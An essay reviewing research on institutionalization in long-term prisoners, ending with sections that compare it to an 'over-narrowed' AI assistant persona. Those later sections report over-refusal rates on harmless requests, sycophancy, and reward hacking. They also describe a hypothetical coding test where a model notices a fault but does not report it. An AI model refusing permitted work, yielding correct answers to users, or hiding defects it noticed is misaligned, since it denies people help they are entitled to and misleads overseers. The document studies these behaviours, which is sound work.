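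The effect of refusals on a study of initiative is harder to predict, because apathetic men might not bother to take part while submissive men might agree to anything. Refusals also depend on who asks. About 30% of the men refused when prison staff first approached them about the Durham study, but almost none did when the researchers spoke to them in person.

Releases could bias the results in the other direction. If the Parole Board prefers to release men with plans, men without them will stay in prison longer, and a survey of long-serving prisoners will exaggerate the harm. Poor measures could have hidden a loss of initiative, but selective release could have created the appearance of one, so the two objections to Bonta and Gendreau do not fully support each other.

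Averages may also hide changes in opposite directions. Larry Bukstel and Peter Kilmann, who reviewed 90 studies in 1980, found that some prisoners got worse, some improved and others stayed the same. If prison had greatly helped some of the Durham men and greatly harmed others, their changes in IQ should have varied much more than those of men outside. They varied only slightly more, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points against 4.6 for total IQ. Initiative can't be checked in the same way because nobody measured it in both groups.

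### Very long sentences that began in youth

Much of this research concerned sentences that would now seem fairly short for murder. In England and Wales, the average minimum term for a mandatory life sentence for murder rose from 12.5 years in 2003 to 21.1 years in 2012, according to *Experiencing long term imprisonment from young adulthood*, the official report of a study by Susie Hulley, Ben Crewe and Serena Wright. They studied men and women who had received life sentences with minimum terms of at least 15 years at age 25 or younger. They interviewed 147 people and surveyed about twice as many, at early, middle and late stages of their sentences.

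The early years were the worst. Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, summarizes the prisoners' accounts of shock, anger and a kind of vertigo when they tried to imagine the time ahead. Most said they could not think about the future and lived day by day. They felt they were treading water and had very little control over their lives.

People further into their sentences generally reported less severe problems and described themselves differently. Many had come to terms with their offence, found ways to manage time, and taken up education, religion or helping other prisoners. Crewe, Hulley and Wright interpreted this as a change in how people used what freedom they had, from mostly reacting to events early on to no longer resisting the sentence and choosing goals they could pursue within it.

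On this reading, adaptation is active coping, nearly the opposite of institutionalization. The reading is persuasive when prisoners describe things they started themselves. A woman who enrols on a degree course and plans her weeks around the essays has more initiative than one who spends her first year shouting at officers, even if both spend the same hours in a cell. The interviewers asked prisoners directly how much control they felt they had and what they did with it, which researchers in most older studies had not done.

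Prisoners' accounts are less persuasive when they describe only acceptance. A man who simply went along with the schedule could also say that he was swimming with the tide, and Wing might have described his attitude as gradual acquiescence. Interviews alone may not distinguish him from a man who adapted deliberately, because both have stopped fighting and both may be proud of it. A better sign would be whether a prisoner signs up for an activity that nobody reminds him to attend.

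The study also compared different people at each stage, so it cannot show that anyone moved from reacting to planning. Many people who are impulsive at 20 are more thoughtful at 35, in prison or out. Prisoners who have spent years explaining to staff how they have changed may also have learned to describe growth whether or not it happened.

The official report describes adaptation as having drawbacks as well as benefits. Most participants who were some way into their sentences said that coping with prison had changed them profoundly. These changes included social withdrawal, which the report says might make it harder to return to life outside. For example, trusting nobody can be sensible on a prison wing but can leave a person without friends after release.

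### Self-control and attention

Some recent research has looked for changes much earlier in imprisonment. Meijers, Harte and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Self-Control after 3 Months of Imprisonment; A Pilot Study*, studied men in an Amsterdam remand prison, which holds people awaiting trial or sentence. They tested the men's executive functions, the mental abilities used to plan, pay attention and resist impulses. The 37 men in the follow-up spent an estimated six and a half hours in bed during the day.

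The researchers tested 130 men in their first week but only 37 again after three months, largely because many had left. More of the 37 were violent offenders, though at the start they did not differ significantly from the others on the tests. Three of the eight measures changed significantly:

| Measure | First week | After 3 months | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of points the men bet on a gambling task | 51% | 60% | 0.7 higher |
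| Variation in reaction time, a sign of poorer attention | 72 ms | 85 ms | 0.3 higher |
| Planning problems solved in the fewest moves | 7.8 | 8.9 | 0.6 higher |

Meijers and colleagues concluded that imprisonment may reduce self-control. They attributed the improvement in planning to practice, and argued that practice should also have improved attention, so the real decline might be larger than measured. This argument is reasonable for attention but less convincing for gambling, where betting more is not necessarily worse. A man who has played before may bet more because he understands the odds, or because he knows the points are worth nothing.

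Two other measures of impulsive behaviour showed slightly better control, but the changes were not significant. The men had been in prison nearly four times before, on average, so few can have been there for the first time. Because the study had no comparison group outside prison, it cannot separate the effects of prison from those of repeating the tests or waiting for a trial.

Rebecca Umbach, Adrian Raine and Noelle Leonard reported a larger study in the same year. They tested 197 males aged 16 to 18 in a New York jail and retested them after four months. The task required participants to respond to some facial expressions and hold back for others, and they did worse at the retest. The decline is surprising because teenagers tend to improve at such tasks as they grow up. The researchers had randomly assigned dormitories to a programme that included mindfulness training or to a comparison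 programme. Since everyone was in jail, the random assignment tested the effect of the training, not of confinement.

In *Beliefs about mental health in incarcerated males*, a few of the prisoners interviewed thought that adapting to prison had harmed their mental health by changing their brains. The short-term studies make a decline in self-control plausible, but they measured performance on tasks, not brain damage, and did not follow anyone for years.

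Comparing prisoners with people outside cannot show whether prison changed them. *Rewriting the crime divide*, a recent study from Colombia, found that prisoners had poorer working memory than a comparison group, but the difference may have existed before their arrest. *Alterations in executive functions in inmates convicted for violent behavior*, a review of research from 2007 to 2018, found that violent offenders generally did worse than non-violent ones. Since violent offenders also tend to receive longer sentences, a survey could find poorer self-control among long-term prisoners even if prison had no effect on it.

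These tests also do not measure initiative. A man may gamble recklessly on a researcher's tablet test but never start anything on his own, and another may solve every planning puzzle but make no plans in his own life. Poor attention could be connected with apathy if a man has stopped trying, but boredom with a test he has already taken would look the same.

The most recent long follow-up, *Predictors of misconduct between and within adults serving long-term sentences* (2026), covers 1,125 people over 16 years, so it can separate lasting differences between prisoners from changes in the same person. But its outcomes are major and minor misconduct, and a disciplinary record doesn't show why someone stopped breaking rules. A man who broke rules every month at 22 and never at 38 may have matured, learned to cope or given up trying to change anything.

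## Dependence and lost initiative after release

It is hard to tell from a prisoner's behaviour after release whether he has come to depend on being told what to do. Nobody now tells him when to get up, but his money, home, family and legal position all change on the same day as his routine, and any of these changes could stop him from acting.

Most studies of long sentences tested people who were still in custody, where the prison's routine can hide their dependence on it.

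### Habits that help inside

Haney regards the changes prison causes as normal reactions to abnormal conditions, not as an illness. Prisoners usually develop coping habits without noticing. Haney expects these habits to grow stronger with time served and to form most easily in people who enter prison young, before they have run their own lives. The habits do harm when they outlast the conditions that made them useful.

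| Habit | Use inside | Cost outside | Haney's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the prison's timetable and rules | Keeps him out of trouble with staff | He struggles to organize a day or restrain himself | No study of behaviour, and one of beliefs about control |
| Constant alertness and distrust | Gives early warning of an attack | He cannot relax or trust his family | A survey in one prison |
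| Hiding emotion | Shows no weakness to exploit | He stays distant from his partner and children | A prison administrator's remark and studies of serving prisoners |
| Withdrawal | Makes him inconspicuous | He has nobody to turn to | Descriptions of long-term prisoners |

The evidence is strongest for alertness. In McCorkle's Tennessee survey, more than 40% of the prisoners said they avoided dangerous parts of the prison, and about as many said they spent extra time in their cells for safety. However, the survey covered only their behavior in prison and did not follow them after release.

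The closest evidence on dependence is a 1975 study by the psychologist Hanna Levenson. Prisoners who had served longer, or had been in solitary confinement more often, were more likely to believe that powerful other people controlled their lives. These beliefs might fade after release.

Haney's account of what happens after release rests mostly on his own judgement as a psychologist. He describes people who seem fine at first, partly because prison has taught them to hide what they feel, but who are overwhelmed when a problem comes up that they could not have planned for. This is plausible, and a good reason not to judge anyone by their first few weeks after release. But Haney gives no figures for how often it happens, and his account fits both people who fail at once and people who fail later.

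Individual cases are hard to interpret too. GBH's *Why people leave prison more broken than when they entered* (2023) describes Delvalle, who had been paroled almost a year earlier after seven and a half years in prison. He was so alert in public that his 11-year-old daughter often asked why he kept looking around. Haney would expect this, but Delvalle was convicted of attempted murder after a man broke into his home and tried to rob him, and a break-in like that could make anyone watchful.

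### A post-incarceration syndrome

Terence Gorski, an addiction specialist, coined the term "post-incarceration syndrome" in 2001. WVXU's *What is post-incarceration syndrome?* (2024) reports that campaigners still wanted the American Psychiatric Association to add the syndrome to its manual of mental disorders. The University of Cincinnati's *Shedding light on post-incarceration syndrome* (2024), which describes a project on it, says there is still little research.

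In the best-known study, *Is there a recognizable post-incarceration syndrome among released “lifers”?*, Liem and Kunst (2013) interviewed only 25 people, who had served an average of 19 years of a life sentence. The interviews took place in Boston, and two of the 25 were women (Prison Insider, *How prison changes people*). Liem and Kunst compared their accounts with the symptoms of known disorders, mainly post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD have unwanted memories of a terrible event, avoid reminders of it, feel numb or cut off from others, and stay on guard.

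The former prisoners described symptoms of PTSD along with three other features:

- institutionalized personality traits, such as distrust and difficulty making decisions;
- social-sensory disorientation, or being confused by places and social situations;
- alienation, a sense of not belonging in the world outside.

Liem and Kunst concluded that the combination was a distinct subtype of PTSD caused by long imprisonment.

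The three features are less distinct than this suggests. Distrust resembles the watchfulness of PTSD, and alienation resembles its feeling of being cut off. Disorientation seems more unusual, but the streets, prices and telephones might also confuse an emigrant who came home after 19 years. Only the difficulty with decisions clearly resembles institutionalization syndrome.

To establish a syndrome, researchers have to show that its symptoms occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose 15 of 25 people distrust others and 15 have trouble making decisions. Even if the two problems are unrelated, nine people on average will have both, and an interviewer could easily mistake that overlap for a syndrome.

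Researchers also have to show that the symptoms are more common after long imprisonment than in similar people who served little or no time. Liem and Kunst had no such comparison group. The International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (2024) reports that 17.8% of imprisoned men and 40.4% of imprisoned women have had PTSD at some point in their lives, compared with 3.9% of the general population. It adds that prisoners' exposure to violence often began in childhood. Some of the 25 might therefore have had PTSD regardless of how long they served. Useful comparison groups would include people who had served two years for similar crimes and people from the same neighbourhoods who had never been to prison.

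Such a comparison might not support the emphasis on long sentences. A review by Piper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between PTSD and traumatic events in prison, such as abuse and solitary confinement, which means these events account for about a tenth of the variation in PTSD between people. PTSD was not significantly related to time served, which suggests that what happens to a prisoner matters more than how long he stays. It was also not significantly related to mental health problems before prison, so the review does not support earlier illness as the explanation either.

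Doctors may also mistake adaptation to prison for a personality disorder. *Neither mad nor bad?*, a study of antisocial personality disorder in formerly incarcerated adults, points out that suspicion, aggression and ease with deceit count towards that diagnosis but are also ways of getting by in prison. It proposes comparing people who have been to prison with people who have only been arrested. This is better than a comparison with the general public because both groups have been in trouble with the police. However, those who went to prison will usually have committed more serious crimes.

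### Men who had committed no crime

If criminal character explains the difficulties of released prisoners, innocent people released from prison should not have them. In *Psychological Consequences of Wrongful Conviction and Imprisonment*, Grounds (2004) reported on 18 British men he had assessed after the courts quashed their convictions. Fifteen had received life sentences for murder, and the other three had received shorter terms for other crimes.

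Grounds found lasting personality changes, PTSD and other psychiatric disorders. The men also had trouble with practical skills, finding a purpose and, above all, their families. He compared their condition to that of war veterans and thought that long imprisonment had probably caused at least some of it.

This is good evidence that criminal character is not the whole explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of confinement. The men had also been arrested and tried for something they had not done, and disbelieved for years. Burtt (2022), in *Progression and parole*, notes that wrongly convicted people often show worse trauma than other former prisoners, which suggests that the injustice itself does harm. The injustice could also make a man distrustful or bitter without making him dependent.

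The men also reached Grounds by referral, so they may have been more troubled than others whose convictions had been overturned. Grounds has since listed more than 60 such assessments in his CV, most of them reports for compensation claims. If many of the 18 were also claiming compensation, lawyers had a reason to refer the worst cases and the men had a reason to dwell on their difficulties, though this doesn't mean they were exaggerating. Grounds called for a study of a representative group.

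*Experiencing Wrongful and Unlawful Conviction* reports on in-person interviews with a larger group of 55 people, a substantial portion of whom had clinical anxiety, depression or PTSD. This makes it less likely that such problems merely reflect who happened to be referred, but the study did not measure initiative.

*Release and Adjustment* (Jamieson and Grounds, 2005) draws on interviews with three groups of men: the wrongly convicted, former prisoners from Ireland and Northern Ireland who were mainly Republican, and Canadians who had served life sentences. Although the groups differed in guilt, motive and country, all three described losing years of their lives, feeling out of step with the present, and finding their closest relationships permanently changed.

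The Canadians had not been wrongfully convicted, so injustice cannot be the only cause. But the researchers used the same style of interview each time, which may have led to similar answers. These effects are also mostly losses, and a man can grieve over missing his children's childhood and still be able to plan his week.

### Poverty, supervision and lost years

Much of what looks like dependence after release may be a lack of money. The Life After Exoneration Program surveyed nearly sixty wrongly convicted Americans and found that a third relied on family or friends for money when they left prison. In Britain, according to The Justice Gap's *'Stigmatised'*, MPs heard that half of all victims of miscarriages of justice were homeless within six months of winning their appeals. A man who sleeps on his sister's sofa because he can't afford the deposit on a flat may still know how to live alone.

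*Incarceration as a catalyst for worsening health* lists other common obstacles, including unemployment, interrupted medication, poor transport, and bureaucratic barriers to services. Many of these would defeat even a person with plenty of initiative. Skills also go out of date. Someone who has been in prison since 2005 has never bought a train ticket on a phone, and at 50 he may have no work history that an employer would recognize.

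Supervision can create dependence directly. A person on parole may need permission to move house, travel or change jobs, so waiting for an officer's approval can be obedience rather than apathy. Liem, in *After Life Imprisonment*, found that parole conditions often clashed with what former life-sentence prisoners needed for their mental health. In Leiden University's *Life after a life sentence* (2016), she recommends giving life-sentence prisoners some control over their lives before release. Haney had similarly called for prisons with "pockets of autonomy" and for gradual preparation well before the release date.

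These causes are often impossible to separate in one person. *Us helping us* describes Mr. J, an early patient at a New Orleans clinic for former prisoners. He first went to prison at 16 and spent his adult life there. After that he was homeless for more than ten years, had no job and no family in town, and began coming to the clinic every day. He may have been looking for the routine he had lost, or he may have had nowhere else to go, or both. Because he had never lived outside as an adult, prison had kept him from acquiring independence rather than taking it away.

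Practical hardship does not explain all the distress prisoners feel outside. In *Beliefs about mental health in incarcerated males*, serving prisoners described feeling that everyone was watching them on short furloughs. They sweated, trembled and panicked when they could not get away. These men still had a bed and meals in prison, so homelessness and hunger could not be the cause. They blamed prisonization, though people who were already anxious in crowds before their arrest might also blame it.

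### A missed appointment

A man released after 15 years in prison might miss a morning appointment with his parole officer for any of several reasons, which call for different remedies. The officer might write that the man lacks motivation.

| Explanation | What happened that morning | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on prompts | He was dressed and ready, but nobody told him to leave | A call when it is time to go |
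| Alertness | He panicked on a crowded bus and got off | An appointment by telephone |
| Distrust | He feared that the officer would send him back to prison | An officer he knows |
| Poverty | He had no fare, or would have lost a day's pay | A bus pass or an evening appointment |
| Outdated skills | The office changed the time in an email he could not open | A letter, or help with email |
| Earlier habits | He forgot, as he often did before prison | A diary or a reminder |

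Supervision also makes ordinary forgetfulness look worse, because people have more appointments to miss and a missed one, unlike a missed dental appointment, can go on their record as a violation. If a man misses one appointment in ten and has four a year, he has about a 34% chance of missing at least one in a year. With two a month, the chance is 92%. Reason Foundation's *Text message reminders reduce parole probation violations* cites a Michigan analysis in which failure to report made up over a third of all recorded parole violations.

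A trial in Arkansas tested one remedy, text message reminders. People on probation or parole in the state were missing about 30% of their appointments, according to CrimeSolutions' *Arkansas Community Corrections Texting Protocol*. In *Reducing Missed Appointments for Probation and Parole Supervision*, Hastings and Thomas compared reminders sent at different times, randomly assigned among 3,470 people. A reminder the day before cut no-shows by 29%, but one sent two days before had no significant effect.

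Many people on probation have never served a long sentence, so this is not proof that former prisoners need somebody to direct them. People who have not been through long confinement evidently respond to prompts too. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (2023) cites a Nebraska experiment in which postcards cut missed court dates by up to 34% among people facing minor charges. Most of the missed appointments in Arkansas would still have been missed with a text the day before, so forgetting was probably not the only problem.

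The dependence explanation predicts more specifically that reminders should help more after 15 years in prison than after one, among otherwise similar people. A trial could test this by recording time served. It would also need to include appointments that people wanted to keep, such as a visit to a daughter, because someone who depends on prompts should miss those too.

### How long the difficulties last

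Some distress eases soon after release. *Changes in Depression and Stress after Release from a Tobacco-Free Prison* measured people's depression and stress before release and again three weeks afterwards. About 70% improved and about 30% got worse. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the improvement lasted, especially if Haney is right that problems may take time to show.

In *Longitudinal trajectories of mental health problems and their association with reoffending*, Weber, Baggio and colleagues (2022) followed a Dutch group first held before trial, grouped people by how their mental health changed over time, and related these patterns to new offences. This design is better than a single interview after release because it can distinguish people who recover from people who were well all along. However, measuring distress and reoffending doesn't show whether people can run their own lives.

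The evidence for lasting dependence comes mainly from accounts of people like Mr. J and the men Jamieson and Grounds interviewed. Clinics and psychiatrists are more likely to see people who are still struggling. Munn (2011), in *Living in the Aftermath*, instead studied success after lengthy imprisonment, which had received little research. People who have done well can show that recovery is possible, but not how common it is.

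In a British doctoral thesis on people who had served mandatory life sentences, Rusu (2022) describes them soon after release as on a "mission" to rebuild their lives, which is nearly the opposite of apathy. But the people with the least initiative may not have been granted parole.

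## What an over-narrowed AI assistant identity might look like

Some common complaints about AI assistants, that they are bland, agree too readily and wait for instructions, resemble Barton's description of the apathetic, submissive patient. Some developers publish the same language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Researchers can compare the two versions, which is closer to a controlled comparison than they can get with a prisoner, since they can't observe the same man with and without fifteen years in prison.

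A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The resulting "base model" can continue many kinds of text, including ghost stories and tax forms. Developers then put it through post-training, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference training, developers adjust it towards answers that people or other models rated more highly. Some models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems such as sums. The finished model answers as a fairly constant character, called the assistant persona. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that the base model has already learned to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them.

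An over-narrowed assistant identity would be a persona so restricted that it lacks useful initiative, judgement and range even where people want them. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that any model fits it. The comparison with patients and prisoners only suggests which behaviour to look for, without assuming that a model suffers, that post-training confines some earlier self, or that anything in a model corresponds to years served. A base model is not much like a person before admission, since it has no steady character and often cannot follow a simple instruction, so post-training adds many of the abilities that it might also restrict.

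### Where the default persona lies

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. They told each model to act as each of 275 characters, from a reviewer to a ghost, and asked every character the same 240 questions. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and averaged them for each character. Then they looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

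The main direction was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards the other. On a scale where the two most extreme characters are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end, so it was extreme only on the main one of the ten.

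This does not show that the persona is narrow. Lu and colleagues located the average of the assistant's answers, which does not measure how widely those answers vary. The answers could vary widely even if their average lies at an extreme.

Their other results suggest that post-training holds models only loosely to the persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close the next answer was to the persona.

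A model may keep much of the assistant's character even when it plays someone else. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined features inside a model and found the assistant's own traits active when the model role-played a character for a user, but not when it wrote about characters in a story. A user who asks for a pirate may therefore get one with the assistant's traits, so a test of the range of characters a model can produce should include stories as well as role-play.

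Lu and colleagues also pushed two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both models described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Llama also used words like "creative", "curious" and "open-minded" less often, which is a small sign of narrowing. But a model that stops calling itself curious may still raise useful questions. The result also shows that much of the persona comes from helpful human types already present in the base model, just as prisoners may bring their code in from outside.

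### Similar answers to open questions

Loss of individuality is easier to study, because researchers can ask a model the same question many times. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions based on real users' requests, then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

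These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same question usually are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. Such pairs still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models do seem to repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

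There is also no human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river, but many people would choose a river too. The researchers tried to collect human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Neither group compared the models with their own base versions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did so with Olmo 3, whose developers published a version after every stage. They tested 13 versions on 15 kinds of task, with 16 answers to each prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning:

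| Post-training route | Variety left after fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Think" (trained to reason in writing first) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| "Instruct" (trained to answer directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

Both full routes removed about two-thirds of the variety, though at different stages. The reasoning model lost most of it while learning to imitate the answers of just two other models. The "Instruct" version started from that narrowed model and regained some variety by training on examples from more sources. This suggests the choice of examples matters as well as the method.

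Less variety is not always a loss, because some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from its many different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among correct answers separately. When they excluded errors, less than 10% of the reduction in variety after post-training remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and about 83% on tasks with exact formatting instructions. So post-training mostly removed mistakes on the programming problems and mostly removed acceptable alternatives on the formatting tasks.

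The trade-off between variety and quality is clearest in stories. Variety fell by 63% after post-training, but a language model judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The model with reinforcement learning alone kept its variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found much less variety in stories after post-training. In most of its comparisons, larger post-trained models were less varied than smaller ones, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

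It is less clear whether users can get the variety back. Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off the reasoning model's written reasoning did not help, and concluded that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. But they did not try rewording the question. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the variety within each model's answers rose by 66%, but the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Different wording changes how the answers look, but there is not yet good evidence that it produces more ideas.

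### Agreement with the user

The closest counterpart to submissiveness is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and go along with their beliefs. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it after each stage of training in three open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The table gives the range across the three:

| Behaviour | Base model | After fine-tuning | Final model |
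|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, on the reasonable theory that people reward flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training can increase sycophancy if flattering answers are overrepresented among the highly rated ones. Yang and colleagues found that it did so in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the increase in the first two rows came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers.

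The third row moves the other way in all three models, so post-training did not make them more submissive in every respect. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the difficulty. Whether a model changes its answer depends on how strongly the user influences it and on how firmly it held the answer before. They measured firmness as

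lead = log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer)

and influence, which they call "push", as the amount by which the user's claim reduces this lead. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested one 0.2, the lead is about 1.1. A push of 1.1 would bring the two level. The same push would not change an answer that started at 0.9 against 0.03, because that lead is about 3.4. Post-training tends to make models firmer, so a finished model may change its answers less often even if users influence it just as much.

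Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Every base model already gave more weight to a claim in the question when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models mostly kept their answer when the user replied only that it seemed wrong, but every post-trained version dropped its answer more often than its base model did. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as often as loosely held ones. This looks like compliance, since a model weighing evidence should give up its firmest answers least often.

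The two studies appear to disagree about whether base models give in, but their tests were very different. Yao and colleagues objected without giving an argument and measured the probabilities of the lettered options. Yang and colleagues let the models answer freely and escalated their rebuttals from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. They also had to discard incoherent answers, which were especially common in base models, so selection may have affected the comparison. Post-training might make a model better at resisting a bad argument but worse at resisting plain disapproval.

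### Needless refusal

An over-narrowed assistant might also refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless questions in an older, well-known test set, but 15% to 45% of those in a newer, harder one.

Some apparent refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. On another set of harmless but suspicious-looking questions, the filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so the filter accounted for nearly three-quarters of the apparent refusals. In Chow and Priebe's terms, the filter is closer to a locked door than to a patient's adaptation, and changing the model's persona would not stop it from blocking requests.

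Models also differ greatly in how often they refuse. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of harmless requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%. These figures come from 12 prompts, each repeated five times, so a few badly chosen prompts could have a large effect. Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1% of all the prompts in the test, not just the harmless ones. Post-training evidently doesn't have to make a model refuse as often as the Claude models did, but a model that hardly ever refuses may be helping with things it should not.

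Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed without authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. This recalls Barton's patients who showed no resentment at unfair orders. But an assistant usually has only the user's account, and many people who want to break a sensible rule will call it absurd. A better test would check whether the model still refuses when given independent evidence about the rule.

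### Help that nobody asked for

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models responded to needs that users had implied but not stated, with 624 opportunities to do so across 198 conversations. The models had difficulty offering something useful after finishing a task, and six standard tests of ability only weakly predicted how well they did this. This result is consistent with initiative being partly separate from ability.

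*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) gave models a harder task, in which they had to search for a problem nobody had mentioned, identify it and carry out a suitable solution. The best two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did all of this 40% of the time. Newer models may well do better. A low score also does not show that a model has lost anything, because its base version might have scored close to zero.

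More activity is not always better, either. A search agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) would be useless if it searched forever, even if it found everything. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) scores these agents on whether they find necessary information the user never mentioned and on whether they stop at the right time.

The default persona may leave some ability unused. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), giving models a specific role improved their scores on open-ended tasks in most cases but made them consistently less accurate at following strict instructions. If the default persona is a compromise between these two abilities, a developer who widened it might have to accept more mistakes in following detailed instructions.

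### Signs and tests

The table lists five signs of institutionalization syndrome, with a proposed matching behaviour and test for each. The last column matters most because an assistant can show any of these behaviours for ordinary reasons.

| Human sign | Assistant behaviour | Test | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost initiative | Does exactly what the user asked and omits an obvious, useful next step | Use tasks where experts agree on the next step, with and without an invitation to suggest one | Developers trained it to be brief, or it cannot work out the step |
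| Dependence on permission | Asks before harmless, reversible actions that the request already covers | Vary the risk of each action and count the questions | The request was unclear, or the operator requires confirmation |
| Submissiveness | Drops a correct answer when the user objects without a reason | Object equally often to right and wrong answers | It held the answer weakly |
| Lost individuality | Gives almost the same answer to an open question every time | Count distinct good ideas, and compare with people and with the base model | The question has few good answers, or training removed bad ones |
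| No interest beyond the immediate task | Leaves out a nearby problem that threatens the user's wider aim | Plant a problem and check whether the answer mentions it | It did not detect the problem, or the user wanted a narrow answer |

Any one of these behaviours alone would be a fault. To call them a syndrome, researchers would have to show that they occur together more often than by chance, as with Liem and Kunst's former prisoners. They could measure all five in every published version of a dozen models. If the same stage of training usually made all five worse, "over-narrowed identity" might be a useful name for the result. If agreement with users rose while variety stayed the same, the two would be better treated as separate problems. The existing studies mostly measure one behaviour each, so they don't show whether the five occur together.

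### A failing test

Suppose a programmer at a clinic asks an assistant to fix a failing test (code that checks whether other code works) in the booking program. The test fails because appointments appear an hour late after the clocks change. The assistant can make it pass by correcting the hour in one function. But the underlying fault is that the program stores every time without a time zone, so reminders to patients are probably wrong too.

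The assistant should usually correct the function, mention the time zone problem in a sentence or two, and leave the rest of the program alone. Changing how the program stores times could break bookings that now work, and the programmer may not have the authority to approve it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the character it wants its Claude models to have, similarly recommends that the assistant point out other bugs it finds but not necessarily fix them.

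Researchers should therefore score what the assistant reports separately from what it changes:

| | Leaves the design alone | Changes the design unasked |
|---|---|---|
| **Mentions the fault** | Sensible restraint | Overreach, but the programmer can see it |
| **Does not mention it** | Possible narrowing | Hidden overreach |

A test that counted only changes would not distinguish an assistant that reports a fault from one that says nothing. Hospital staff made a similar mistake when they wrote "gives no trouble" about both contented and apathetic patients.

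The assistant might also have stayed silent because it never detected the fault. To check this, researchers can show the program to a fresh copy of the model and ask directly whether the program has a design problem. Coding agents can often find faults when asked to look, and *PROBE* (2026) reports that 85% of their findings were valid bugs. But the agents tended to find logic errors, while human developers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs, so a fair test has to use a kind of fault the model can usually find.

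Researchers can also read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) applies this to defects in the tests themselves. A reviewing model, without being told which defect is present, if any, lists the defects mentioned in the agent's private reasoning and then those mentioned in its final answer. If a defect appears only in the reasoning, the agent detected it but did not report it. The method can miss cases because written reasoning may be incomplete.

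In a hypothetical test, the model attempts the booking task 100 times in each condition. When asked directly, it identifies the time zone fault in 80 attempts. Given only the original request, it mentions the fault in its reasoning in 50 attempts and in its answer in 20, so in at least 30 attempts it noticed the fault but didn't report it. If the programmer adds "tell me about any other problems, but don't change them", the model reports the fault in 75 attempts, which shows that it was able to do so but usually didn't by default.

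The same request should also be made about programs with no design fault. If the added sentence makes the model report nonexistent problems in 60 of 100 such programs, the programmer will soon stop reading its warnings, and the shorter answers would have been better.

### Controls from the human research

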